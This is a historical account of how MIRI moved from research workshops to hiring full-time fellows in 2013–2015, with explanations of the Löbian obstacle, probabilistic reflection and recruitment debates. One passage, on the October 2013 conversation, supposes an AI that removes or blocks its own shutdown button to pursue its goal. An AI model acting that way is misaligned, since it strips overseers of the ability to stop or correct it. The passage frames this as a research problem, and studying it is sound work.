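# MIRI's move from research workshops to full-time research fellows, 2013–2015

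## Why MIRI chose workshops before hiring in early 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from AI systems smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to make such systems arrive sooner. According to MIRI's timeline, Yudkowsky had realized by 2003 that giving them human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute's research turned to that problem. He was the only person working there until 2004. The institute grew, and from about 2006 most of its work was outreach. It ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and other future technologies, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI that led to the community blog LessWrong.

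Luke Muehlhauser became executive director around the end of 2011, and over the next year the institute handed most of its activities other than research to others. A new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over its training in clear thinking. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations. It became MIRI on January 30, 2013. MIRI (2013) explained in the announcement that researchers had warned they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, so it was already thinking about future recruits. In 2013 MIRI pursued research mainly through workshops with outsiders, most of them a week long. It hired two of the participants in spring 2014, and by the end of 2015 it had a research team of six.

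### From outreach to mathematics

Muehlhauser announced the turn to research before MIRI had decided what kind of research to do. In a December 2012 fundraising appeal, *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), MIRI looked back on twelve years of movement-building and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." It told donors that many qualified researchers were now available, "if we can afford to hire them," and promised to try hard to recruit mathematicians for a "Friendly AI team." Friendly AI was its name for an AI that could continue improving itself while reliably keeping humane values. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that the appeal raised $230,000 for the coming year's operations. Separately, most of the money from the Summit went into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

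Between January and March 2013, MIRI's staff spent dozens of hours on planning and consulted more than twenty outside advisers. On April 13 they published the resulting plan, *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013). Under the plan, MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI.

MIRI cut back on outreach because it doubted that more would add much, and because two university groups with more prestige had begun to do the same work: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. MIRI's media director left in January, partly because of the new communications strategy. In April, MIRI gave up its full-time executive assistant, telling newsletter readers that technical research had changed what it needed from operations.

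Choosing among kinds of research took more argument. MIRI's expository research collected and explained ideas that had existed only in conversation among experts or in old mailing-list threads. Its strategic research studied how technologies would develop and which present actions would most improve the outcome. Its Friendly AI research studied how to build a Friendly AI, and MIRI divided this work into philosophical and mathematical problems. The philosophical problems were still too confusing for anyone to state precisely. MIRI's example was how to extrapolate human values, that is, to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. MIRI hoped that these problems would become mathematical over time. There were precedents, such as Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

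MIRI's standard example of a problem that had already been stated mathematically was the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove in some formal system, and has to decide whether to replace itself with a successor that reasons in the same system. Ideally, it would prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but Löb's theorem blocks this. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true," it can already prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. By ordinary proof, the AI could approve only successors that used weaker systems, so each generation would have to trust less mathematics than the one before. A mathematician can understand this problem and find it interesting without any opinion on whether AI is dangerous. At MIRI's April 11 party marking its "relaunch" as a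 mathematics institute, Qiaochu Yuan, a visiting researcher from UC Berkeley, explained the obstacle to about fifty guests.

MIRI decided against spending much on exposition because a good deal already existed and more was coming, most importantly a book on machine superintelligence by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI still rated strategic research highly when it was done well. One staff researcher, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on it. But strategic research would get the smaller part of the research budget, for three reasons.

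Good strategic work was hard to buy because few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability. Newcomers struggled to catch up because the insiders had never clearly written down most of what they had worked out. This seems somewhat at odds with MIRI's decision to cut exposition, since a shortage of written analysis would be a reason to write more. MIRI's answer was that Bostrom's book should help.

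MIRI also claimed a comparative advantage in Friendly AI. It argued that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side, and that MIRI now served as a hub for the field by hosting workshops. The hub role was still mostly a hope in April 2013, when MIRI had finished one workshop of the new kind and was in the middle of the next. Its public technical record was also short. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser counted only three "somewhat technical" papers up to 2012, along with some philosophical writing on decision theory and a few non-technical works. But MIRI only had to be ahead of others to have a comparative advantage, and hardly anyone else was working on the subject.

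The third reason was what MIRI called academic "traction." Strategic arguments about AI were speculative, crossed several disciplines and depended on assumptions that other scholars might not share, for instance about how fragile human values are. Scholars could work on a sharply stated mathematical problem without accepting those assumptions. MIRI preferred mathematics to Friendly AI philosophy for much the same reasons, since good philosophical work was also hard to buy and slow to gain traction.

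MIRI had one piece of evidence that its work was gaining traction, and cited it twice that April, in the strategy post and in the newsletter. In March it had put online a draft paper from its November 2012 workshop, on a logic that can assign probabilities to its own statements. Within hours, several professional mathematicians had read the draft and commented on it, including Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. This was a new sort of attention for an organization whose public face had been a futurist conference. But it is thin evidence, because a mathematician can write a comment in a few minutes, and understanding a problem well enough to comment doesn't mean he will choose to work on it. By the end of the year Muehlhauser had noticed this gap. He wrote in the review that exposure to MIRI's problems had not led to as much independent work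 as he had hoped, and that people who approached them simply as mathematics could spend all day on a related problem that had no discernible value for Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser gave further reasons that October in a discussion with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two of MIRI's technical critics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy published the transcript as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that civilization was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it." Muehlhauser partly agreed, but he also expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to design such a system. He thought technical problems attracted stronger thinkers, some of whom would then turn to strategy. He was already recruiting workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book.

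Steinhardt was not persuaded that AI researchers generally saw the importance of reflection, the family of problems that includes the Löbian obstacle. He also thought the talk of attracting the most intelligent people was too simple, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the best ones for this job. If he was right, MIRI could hold a very successful workshop of mathematicians and still learn little about how to make AI safe.

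### The case for testing before hiring

Nine days before the strategy post, Muehlhauser had published MIRI's *The Lean Nonprofit* (2013), an essay on how a charity might borrow from startups. It drew on Eric Ries's book *The Lean Startup*, which advises founders to release a crude version of a product as soon as possible, learn from experiments on real customers, and change course when the results call for it. In one of Ries's examples, Nick Swinmurn, the founder of the shoe retailer Zappos, wanted to know whether people would buy shoes online. He photographed shoes in local shops, posted the pictures, and bought each pair at full price when an order came in. This could never have grown into a business, but it let him test demand without paying to build up a stock.

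A charity cannot copy this directly, because it has no profits by which to judge its progress and may lose sight of its purpose if it chases growth for its own sake. Muehlhauser therefore borrowed Ries's distinction between a vision, which rarely changes, and the strategies and products that serve it, which can change often. MIRI would keep its mission fixed and experiment with the means.

Workshops gave MIRI an inexpensive way to test how to do research before hiring anyone. MIRI expected the remaining workshops of 2013 to have four to eight participants and to cost about $5,000 each, or roughly 2 percent of what the winter appeal had raised. It could change the format, topic and people from one workshop to the next. Hiring a researcher would commit far more money to one person and one way of working before MIRI knew which people and ways of working were any good. In its strategy post, MIRI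 therefore promised "several" workshops but did not commit to hiring: "We may hire new mathematical researchers, but we might not." It would be more likely to hire once it had more evidence about how to produce this kind of research efficiently.

Money was also a factor. MIRI described itself as "somewhat funding limited" in hiring new researchers, but it introduced the lean argument with the words "More to the point." This was a change from December, when it had told donors that researchers were available to hire and only funds were lacking. MIRI did not explain the shift, but the success of the November workshop probably contributed to it. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute had held that workshop mostly to test ideas about team size and about whether the problem was tractable at all. It had only a small hope of a significant result,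 but it got one. Only one of the resulting paper's four authors, Yudkowsky, worked at MIRI. Two were at Google and one was at UC Berkeley, as MIRI noted when it released the draft. Outsiders with other commitments had evidently been able to contribute without being hired.

Besides running workshops, MIRI planned for Yudkowsky to write up open problems, beginning with the Löbian obstacle, so that mathematicians elsewhere could see what there was to work on. MIRI also invited applications for visiting fellowships, which it thought were often the best way to get up to speed on its research. An earlier visiting program had built up MIRI's Bay Area following, and several later staff members had come out of that community.

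Hiring remained a goal while MIRI ran the workshops. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser listed three aims for the workshops and the problem descriptions. The first was to find people whom MIRI should employ full-time, and the others were to expose more researchers to the problems and to make progress on them. He wrote this when MIRI already expected to make two hires, so hindsight may have influenced the order. Still, the December promise to recruit a Friendly AI team suggests that MIRI intended to hire.

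The argument assumes that a week's work by visitors is a reasonable guide to what full-time staff would achieve, which MIRI did not defend at the time. The November workshop itself gives reasons for doubt. By Yudkowsky's account, Paul Christiano, the Berkeley member of the group, arrived with the central idea, so the week drew on earlier thinking. The draft paper then took until late March to appear, and it was the participants who estimated that the week had produced the equivalent of one to three papers. A staff researcher would have to find the ideas, write up the results and keep working through months without progress, and a good week in a group is weak evidence about any of that. The people may differ as well, since someone happy to give MIRI a week might not want to leave a university or Google.

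A workshop let MIRI watch people do research on its own problems, and other ways of judging candidates were poor. MIRI's earlier thinking about recruitment had relied on contest mathematics. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, an essay from June 2012, set the bar for team members at about the level of a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also demanded so much altruism, trustworthiness and commitment that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be "very close to 0." Commenters objected that olympiad results are a doubtful measure of research ability. One suggested past achievement in original mathematics instead, and another replied that young people seldom have any to show. A week-long workshop partly avoids that problem because participants can show their ability without a track record.

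But the 2012 essay also proposed trying candidates out for three months before choosing among them, twelve times as long as the typical workshop MIRI settled on a year later. The visiting fellowships could have made up some of the difference. MIRI also never specified how much evidence would be enough to start hiring. Swinmurn knew people wanted to buy shoes online once they paid for them. MIRI had no sign as clear as that, and it left the timing to its later judgment.

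## The 2013 workshops and what they produced

The workshop that gave MIRI its method took place in Berkeley from November 11 to 18, 2012. The four attendees were Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. According to *Research Workshops*, MIRI's list of its meetings and attendees, the group was trying one approach to the Löbian obstacle. The workshop's main result was a theorem about truth, which the four wrote up as "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic."

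### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936 shows that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, meaning a formula that holds of all the true sentences in the language and no others. Such a language can encode its sentences as numbers, which lets a sentence refer to itself. With a truth predicate, one could therefore write a sentence G equivalent to "G is not true." This would produce the liar paradox, because G would be true exactly if it were not true.

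Logicians usually respond to paradoxes of self-reference in one of two ways. One is to define truth for a language only in a second, richer language, which then needs a third language to define its own truth. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found the second response unsatisfying. In an excerpt that appeared in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they pointed out that nothing limits how many sentences end up undefined, and that many harmless self-referential statements end up undefined along with the paradoxes. They instead gave every sentence a probability. Their language has no truth predicate, but it has a symbol P for the probabilities the system itself assigns.

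The reflection principle ties this symbol to the actual probabilities. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

In other words, if the system gives φ a probability between a and b, it is certain that the probability is in that range. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) tests the idea on a probabilistic liar sentence: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system assigns it 20 percent, then by the reflection principle it is certain that the probability is below 30 percent. That makes it certain that the sentence is true, so it should have assigned 100 percent. If it assigns 40 percent, it is certain that the probability is above 30 percent and the sentence is false, so it should have assigned zero. The only consistent probability is exactly 30 percent.

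At 30 percent, it matters that the intervals are open, meaning they exclude their endpoints. Any open interval around 0.3 contains numbers on both sides of it. The system is certain that its probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but no such interval settles whether the probability is below 0.3. The system can therefore give 30 percent to "below" and 70 percent to "not below" without contradiction. If the principle also covered closed intervals, it would apply to the interval from 0.3 to 0.3. The system would then be certain that the probability was exactly 0.3, and therefore that the sentence was false, which would bring back the paradox.

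This approach introduces a very small error. In his *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* (2013), Nate Soares, then at Google, used the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1." By the same reasoning as before, the system has to give it a probability of exactly 1. The system then assigns probability 1 to a false statement, though the statement is wrong by less than any amount one could name. For this reason the principle cannot hold in both directions. Christiano was content with that, and remarked in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he writes code either.

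The group used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such a system exists. Each assignment of probabilities makes certain interval statements true. The assignments that give all of those statements a probability of 1 generally differ from the original one. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that at least one assignment gives a probability of 1 to every interval statement that is true of it, and this assignment satisfies the reflection principle. The theorem does not provide a way to compute it.

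Yudkowsky warned that the Löbian obstacle was still there. To remove it, MIRI would need a computable version of the theory and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it. Soares noted that a system that satisfies the reflection principle also cannot be certain that it does so in general, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, presented a stronger result, that such a system cannot assign even a small positive probability to its own coherence together with a reflection principle stated inside the system. This seems a serious limit for an AI deciding whether to trust a copy of itself, since it would need that kind of general statement.

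Readers of Yudkowsky's post checked the mathematics closely. One noticed that the main theorem, as worded, was trivial. The proof established the stronger claim the group had intended, so the group corrected the wording. Another reader, who had never expected MIRI to produce anything scientifically noteworthy, was impressed. A third found the mathematics interesting but could not see that it was relevant to AI safety.

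### Two agents and Löb's theorem

The obstacle is easiest to see with two agents. Agent A acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build agent B, which is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T. A cannot predict everything B will do (if it could, there would be little point in building B), so A has to reason about B's actions in general.

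A can read B's code and prove that B takes an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that B's actions are safe, A also needs to know that if T proves an action safe, then it is safe. People assume this kind of thing whenever they trust a proof in arithmetic. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for actions that T already proves safe, so A must still check B's actions one at a time. If T could prove for every statement that its being provable in T makes it true, T could do so for "0 = 1," and would then prove that 0 = 1.

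A commenter on Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) suggested that A could just confirm that B will act only on proofs of safety and will impose the same restriction on any agent it builds. This changes A's rule, which requires a proof that building B is safe. A proof that B will follow the restriction establishes that safety only if everything T proves is true. A could approve B if it had the truth of T's theorems as an extra assumption, but B would lack that assumption and could not approve a copy of itself.

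### From April to December

MIRI tried a much larger format for its next workshop, from April 3 to 24, 2013. Twelve people took part, but scheduling problems meant that only five stayed for all three weeks. In MIRI's review of the year, Muehlhauser described the workshop as an attempt to tackle as many problems as possible with as many people as MIRI could gather, to learn quickly which problems were tractable and which researchers were likely to contribute later. The three lines of work that advanced the most included a better version of the reflection principle and improvements to "parametric polymorphism," an approach to the Löbian obstacle devised by Benya Fallenstein of Bristol University.

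The third was a paper on cooperation that built on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire of the University of Wisconsin, and here Löb's theorem helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate, rather than waiting for each other forever. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. So one can prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate," and by Löb's theorem one can then prove that both cooperate.

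Encouraged by the April workshop, MIRI decided to hold more, with fewer people and narrower subjects. Each of the remaining four lasted a week. Eight people came in July to work on the Löbian obstacle and on logical uncertainty, the question of what probabilities to give mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Muehlhauser judged that the July group made less progress per day than the April group.

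The July workshop's chief result was negative. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can check any single case, and one might want confidence in the conjecture to approach certainty as more cases pass. Will Sawin of Princeton proved that if a coherent scheme for assigning probabilities, which a computer can approximate, does this for every true statement of that form, it will give a probability of zero to some true statements at the next level of complexity. These have the form "for every number there is another such that...," like the conjecture that there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by two. The result was awkward because the whole purpose of using probabilities here was to avoid being completely wrong about what one cannot prove.

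At the September workshop, eleven people worked on decision theory. They brainstormed well-defined problems and extended LaVictoire's work on cooperation. They also made some progress in formalizing updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy in advance instead of first updating on what it observes. The workshop produced no single major theorem, but it did produce new puzzles, including a variant of Newcomb's problem, a standard test case in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice.

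The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop at Oxford, the first outside Berkeley. Its eleven participants returned to logical uncertainty and self-trust. Thirteen people built on their work at the December workshop in Berkeley, which covered the same subjects. Only July's workshop had stayed within the planned four to eight participants.

By December, MIRI was also trying to write up its results faster. Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) explained that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so participants now set aside time to write quickly during the workshop and in the days just after it. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the resulting work. In one report, Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound formal systems in which each proves the next one consistent. This suggests that a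 line of successors could each trust a little less mathematics than the one before without ever running out. Another report by Fallenstein discussed how one form of parametric polymorphism still loses mathematical strength. Yudkowsky wrote up the "procrastination paradox," in which an agent that trusts its future self too easily puts off a task forever.

A reader objected that one could always collapse a descending sequence of this general kind into a single system, so an agent would have no reason to use a weaker one. Fallenstein replied that anyone can strengthen a sound system by adding the assumption that it is consistent. By the reader's argument, nobody should use any sound system, including ordinary arithmetic.

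Jeremy Hahn of Harvard wrote the report on logical uncertainty. Suppose you learn that exactly 90 percent of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have a certain property, and then pick one of those numbers with some arbitrary formula. You would expect it to have the property with a probability of 90 percent, but a scheme that Abram Demski of the University of Southern California had proposed gave about 50 percent. Demski's scheme builds a random theory sentence by sentence, and simple sentences tend to come up early. It can therefore decide whether a sentence about a number with a short description is true by something like a coin flip, long before the 90 percent rule constrains the outcome.

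In the discussion under *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, one reader argued that the report had accounted for the evidence incorrectly, and that the right calculation gives 90 percent. Hahn could believe that something was wrong, "given how rushed I was writing it," and offered a different example that he thought captured the worry better. Another reader found the new example clarifying but still doubted that the problem was serious. MIRI had given up some reliability for speed, which is reasonable for working notes as long as nobody treats them as finished papers.

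Most of what the workshops achieved started with an idea that someone brought along. Christiano brought his to the first workshop. By Yudkowsky's account, the group spent the week proving that successive versions of it would fail, and found something that looked workable only a day after the workshop was due to end. LaVictoire and Fallenstein had started their approaches before April, Demski had started his before July, and MIRI credited the December reports partly to research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done between workshops. A week together seems to have helped people test and repair ideas, but it is less clear that it helped them come up with new ones.

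### Who came, and what Muehlhauser concluded

Thirty-five researchers, including Yudkowsky, took part in the five workshops of 2013, and seven more people visited for a first day only. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one jointly in philosophy and computer science. Three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Three of the 35 were women. MIRI's visiting mathematicians were mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers, and almost all were under 30.

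Twenty-one people came to only one of the five workshops. The most frequent attendees were Yudkowsky, who came to all five, Fallenstein, who came to four, and Christiano, who came to three. MIRI therefore got to know a few people over several workshops but saw most of the others for only a week.

MIRI opened an application page in June and had received 227 applications by the end of the year, not counting spam and people who were clearly unable to do mathematical research. It had yet to process 47 of them. It judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of these attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI, so the workshops did reach people outside its existing circle. When MIRI asked first-time participants to rate how happy they were that they had come, on a scale from 0 to 10, the median answer was 8.5. This is a good sign that they would come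 back, but people can enjoy a workshop whether or not it leads to useful research.

Muehlhauser judged the year against MIRI's three aims. He considered the workshops a success at finding people to hire, though one of the two expected hires still depended on a visa. Soares, who attended in December, had prepared by studying textbooks from a reading list that MIRI put online in March, and Muehlhauser thought Soares could not have attended without the list. He also judged that MIRI had made research progress, citing the year's papers and reports.

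Muehlhauser was disappointed with the independent follow-up work, although each workshop had opened with a day or two of tutorials, which introduced about 35 people to problems they had not known well. John Baez, a mathematician at UC Riverside, was one of the encouraging cases. He had discussed the truth result online in the spring, and in December he attended a workshop and wrote two blog posts about it. Muehlhauser still thought MIRI needed more experienced participants, who would know the related results and useful research tactics and write better for peer review.

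He also reported that when he tried to interest top researchers in MIRI's problems, perhaps their most common complaint was that the work was not formal enough, or that understanding it would take more effort than they were willing to make. As an example, he pointed to a recorded conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, who had been at the April workshop. But clearer writing took up researchers' time, about two months of it for the paper that set out the Löbian obstacle. For the next problem, Yudkowsky posted his rough thoughts to a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several others turned them into readable posts. The first appeared in December, and MIRI hoped to hire more writers in 2014 so that its researchers could focus on research.

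## Why MIRI began hiring, and how the team grew

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher. Whether to hire more depended partly on who could do the work, which MIRI had argued about with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei in October.

### Who could do the work

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought it needed a large, decentralized field of excellent academics, something like string theory. MIRI was looking for these people among mathematicians through its workshops, but Karnofsky favored looking among the AI academics Steinhardt knew. In the transcript Open Philanthropy published, he argued that academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality," the willingness to choose a problem by how much it matters. He expected good academics to do Friendly AI research well if something other than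 cause neutrality got them interested in it.

Yudkowsky said he would like this plan better if he could picture it working in time. It would require everyone to know how to build a Friendly AI when, five years earlier, nobody had known how to build any AI that powerful. He also doubted that academics would be good at the work, because people kept inventing schemes for safe AI without asking how the schemes could fail, a question anyone trained in computer security asks routinely. Karnofsky replied that people are careless about subjects they don't take seriously, and that early talk in other new fields had been just as poor. Amodei found the argument circular because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, and part of the dispute was whether people should think about that subject his way.

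Yudkowsky did know of one outsider who seemed to be learning. Fallenstein had been working on the problems for many weeks, and Yudkowsky thought that much experience might well produce the skill. Steinhardt's view was somewhat similar. He thought MIRI should judge newcomers by their general abilities, not their proposals, for at least the first 100 hours (more than two working weeks), because they had had no time to practice. On either view, one week was too short to show how good a newcomer would become at this particular work.

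They also disagreed about how to hand a problem to outsiders. Amodei thought it was enough to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, and academics would do the rest. Yudkowsky treasured people who could work from such an explanation but didn't want to rely on finding them. In MIRI's summary of the disagreements, he estimated that MIRI had to solve 50 or 80 percent of a problem before anyone else could take it up. He considered stating the Löbian obstacle to be about half the work. He said the obstacle might never affect a real AI, but it was extremely valuable because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had misunderstood this even after attending a MIRI workshop. The summary lists him on Amodei's side, but in the conversation he conceded that Yudkowsky's way would attract more people, because a mostly solved problem takes little more work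 to turn into a paper.

The group then tried something like Amodei's method by accident. Yudkowsky posed a problem in words: describe an AI that can rewrite itself and still keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt turned this into a program that reads a zero or a one every thousand steps and has to stop when it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that this left out the difficulty. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks as high as possible will stack fewer if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to remove the button. Steinhardt then gave his program a goal and made the stopping rule a constraint, but he agreed that such an AI could obey the rule and still put a hand in front of the button. He now understood the problem, and thought MIRI would have to solve several others first.

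This gave some support to both men's views. A capable outsider had formalized the wrong problem from a plain description, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But the outsider had reached the right problem in a single conversation, without MIRI having to solve half of it for him. He needed someone to correct him, which is a reason to have people work alongside Yudkowsky for a while, whether or not MIRI employs them.

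Muehlhauser was puzzled by the suggestion that MIRI should engage academia, since he already saw much of his job as doing that. Steinhardt answered that their actual disagreement was about how to use academics, and Amodei added that subfields of AI could be quite different. Muehlhauser also worried that someone could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build a powerful AI that wasn't friendly, so it might be unwise to do most of the work in public. That would have been a strong reason for an in-house team, but MIRI gave other reasons when it began to hire.

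### The case for full-time posts

In October Muehlhauser said that very few people treated Friendly AI as "a full-time job or something close to that," which left MIRI with almost nobody to engage with. By January he had a more specific reason, which was that people who treated the problems as pure mathematics drifted into useless work. In a conversation on January 21, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase, he told Steinhardt that those who asked how an AI would use a result had contributed by far the most. In February, in MIRI's review of 2013, he added that finding and stating the problems was a skill that benefited from several years of specializing, although a broad community could then work on many of them.

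Steinhardt had a different explanation, which was that most AI researchers couldn't see what decision theory had to do with safety. He also thought it was unlikely to be relevant. He expected them to see the point of program synthesis more easily, in which software writes other software to meet a formal specification. He advised MIRI to start from society's growing reliance on autonomous systems and to show researchers a specific "next core difficulty." He suggested the problem of turning behavior that people intuitively want into formal requirements. Muehlhauser had once drafted a pitch of this kind, but some people feared it would lead researchers to do work of almost no value. If Steinhardt was right, the workshops drifted partly because of MIRI's choice of problems, which hiring people would not change.

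Muehlhauser made the fullest case for hiring in June 2014, in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*. He wrote that the workshops had shown that newcomers struggled to contribute to the research because they needed better tutorials and more time to think. Friendly AI research was "best done as a full-time career with minimal distractions," he wrote, and only MIRI offered such jobs. MIRI would put recruiting ahead of building a wider field where the two conflicted sharply.

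MIRI knew it could give researchers better tutorials and more time without hiring them. The same plan proposed tutorials in many cities, short workshops just for teaching, and money for MIRIx, MIRI's program of independently organized local workshops. MIRI would also invite researchers who already knew a problem to work on it in Berkeley for a few days. Some of its best collaborators had never been on its staff. Christiano and LaVictoire had both produced central ideas while studying or working elsewhere. In the review of 2013, Muehlhauser credited much of the recent progress in decision theory to a mailing list, and mostly to people outside MIRI such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev.

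These people all worked on the subject for a long time. So the evidence that sustained work helps is fairly good, but the evidence that it has to be done in a full-time post at MIRI is weaker. The best argument for the post is practical, since most people need a salary and few employers would have paid them to think about the Löbian obstacle.

### Two hires and a workshop for veterans

MIRI announced its first two hires, Fallenstein and Soares, on March 13, 2014. At a party for supporters, Muehlhauser (2014) invited longtime followers to mark the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." Neither recruit attended, since Fallenstein was still in Britain and Soares in Seattle. They started in April. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) counted four new researchers, but the other two were part-time. Robby Bensinger wrote explanations of open problems, and Katja Grace studied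 AI forecasting.

MIRI knew Fallenstein, who had been to four workshops, much better than it knew Soares, who had been only to the one in December. It offered Soares a job soon after that workshop, and the announcement mentioned writing among the abilities he had shown there. His case counts against the claim that newcomers can do little in a week, although few newcomers will have worked through so much of MIRI's reading list.

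MIRI also had more money. In 2013 Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple, gave it about $525,000 in XRP, the company's cryptocurrency, according to MIRI's fundraising review. The gift was more than twice what the previous winter's appeal had raised. Muehlhauser later wrote that it let the research program move ahead faster than he had planned. MIRI made its job offer to researchers more competitive as well.

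The next workshop ran from May 3 to 11, and MIRI invited only people who had attended before (MIRI 2014). The nine participants, including the two new fellows, worked on decision theory and self-modifying agents. Muehlhauser had described the workshop as an experiment in which the group could start at the cutting edge because nobody needed to be brought up to speed. He had meant to try several formats that year, but this was the only research workshop of 2014. In its review of the year, MIRI explained that its staff researchers needed time to write up existing results and that it wanted to concentrate on recruiting.

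Other programs partly made up for the shortfall. At least eight visiting researchers came to Berkeley for days or weeks, among them Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, a doctoral student in mathematics at UCLA. By early 2015 there were 14 active MIRIx groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop. The research program had still grown less than Muehlhauser wanted, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment efforts. MIRI raised about $1.24 million in 2014, well short of a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million, but it had decided early on to put recruiting ahead of fundraising, and Muehlhauser thought that was right.

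### From three researchers to six

LaVictoire joined in March 2015. By then many more people were interested in the subject, which MIRI now usually called AI alignment. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out the previous summer. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a conference on AI safety.

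Muehlhauser left at the end of May for a research job at GiveWell, which Karnofsky had helped to found. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, he recalled that he had been reluctant to give up research for the directorship in 2011. The board unanimously chose Soares to replace him from June 1. The change left MIRI with one fewer researcher, and in *Introductions* Soares named growing the research team as one of his top priorities.

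Ten days later Soares took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He described MIRI as "talent-constrained" for the moment, and expected money to become the limit again if hiring went well. Its three researchers were running workshops, assessing recruits and attending conferences while also trying to do research, write it up and publish it. He thought he would differ from Muehlhauser most in seeking more contact with mainstream academia, though he suspected Muehlhauser would have done the same after enlarging the team. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) argued that with more colleagues, each researcher could spend longer on research without interruption.

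MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops that summer, between May and August. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on how an agent can trust successors smarter than itself. Muehlhauser had planned the series before he left. Each workshop was meant to introduce researchers to a topic and start some projects. MIRI's attendance lists include 40 outsiders, at least five of whom had been to a workshop in 2013. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Soares went to all six workshops, which took 18 days of each person's summer. MIRI also sponsored the three-week Summer Fellows program, designed with CFAR, to teach mathematicians and AI researchers some of the skills of alignment research.

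In 2013 MIRI had hoped that a workshop would solve problems and identify recruits at the same time. In 2015 recruitment came first. According to MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), the summer's activities were "aimed at further expanding our research team." Three more fellows started before the end of the year:

| Research fellow | Started | Earlier contact with MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2014 | Four workshops in 2013 |
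| Nate Soares | April 2014 (director from June 2015) | December 2013 workshop |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | Workshops in September 2013 and May 2014 |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | Months of research in her spare time |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | July 2013 workshop |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | Visit in 2014, then a workshop and the Summer Fellows program in 2015 |

The newcomers of 2015 had more varied backgrounds than the olympiad mathematicians MIRI had once imagined. LaVictoire had done applied machine learning in industry, and Taylor had studied machine learning at Stanford, as MIRI (2015) told donors in August. Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked as an algorithmic stock trader. Their backgrounds partly addressed Steinhardt's point about skills.

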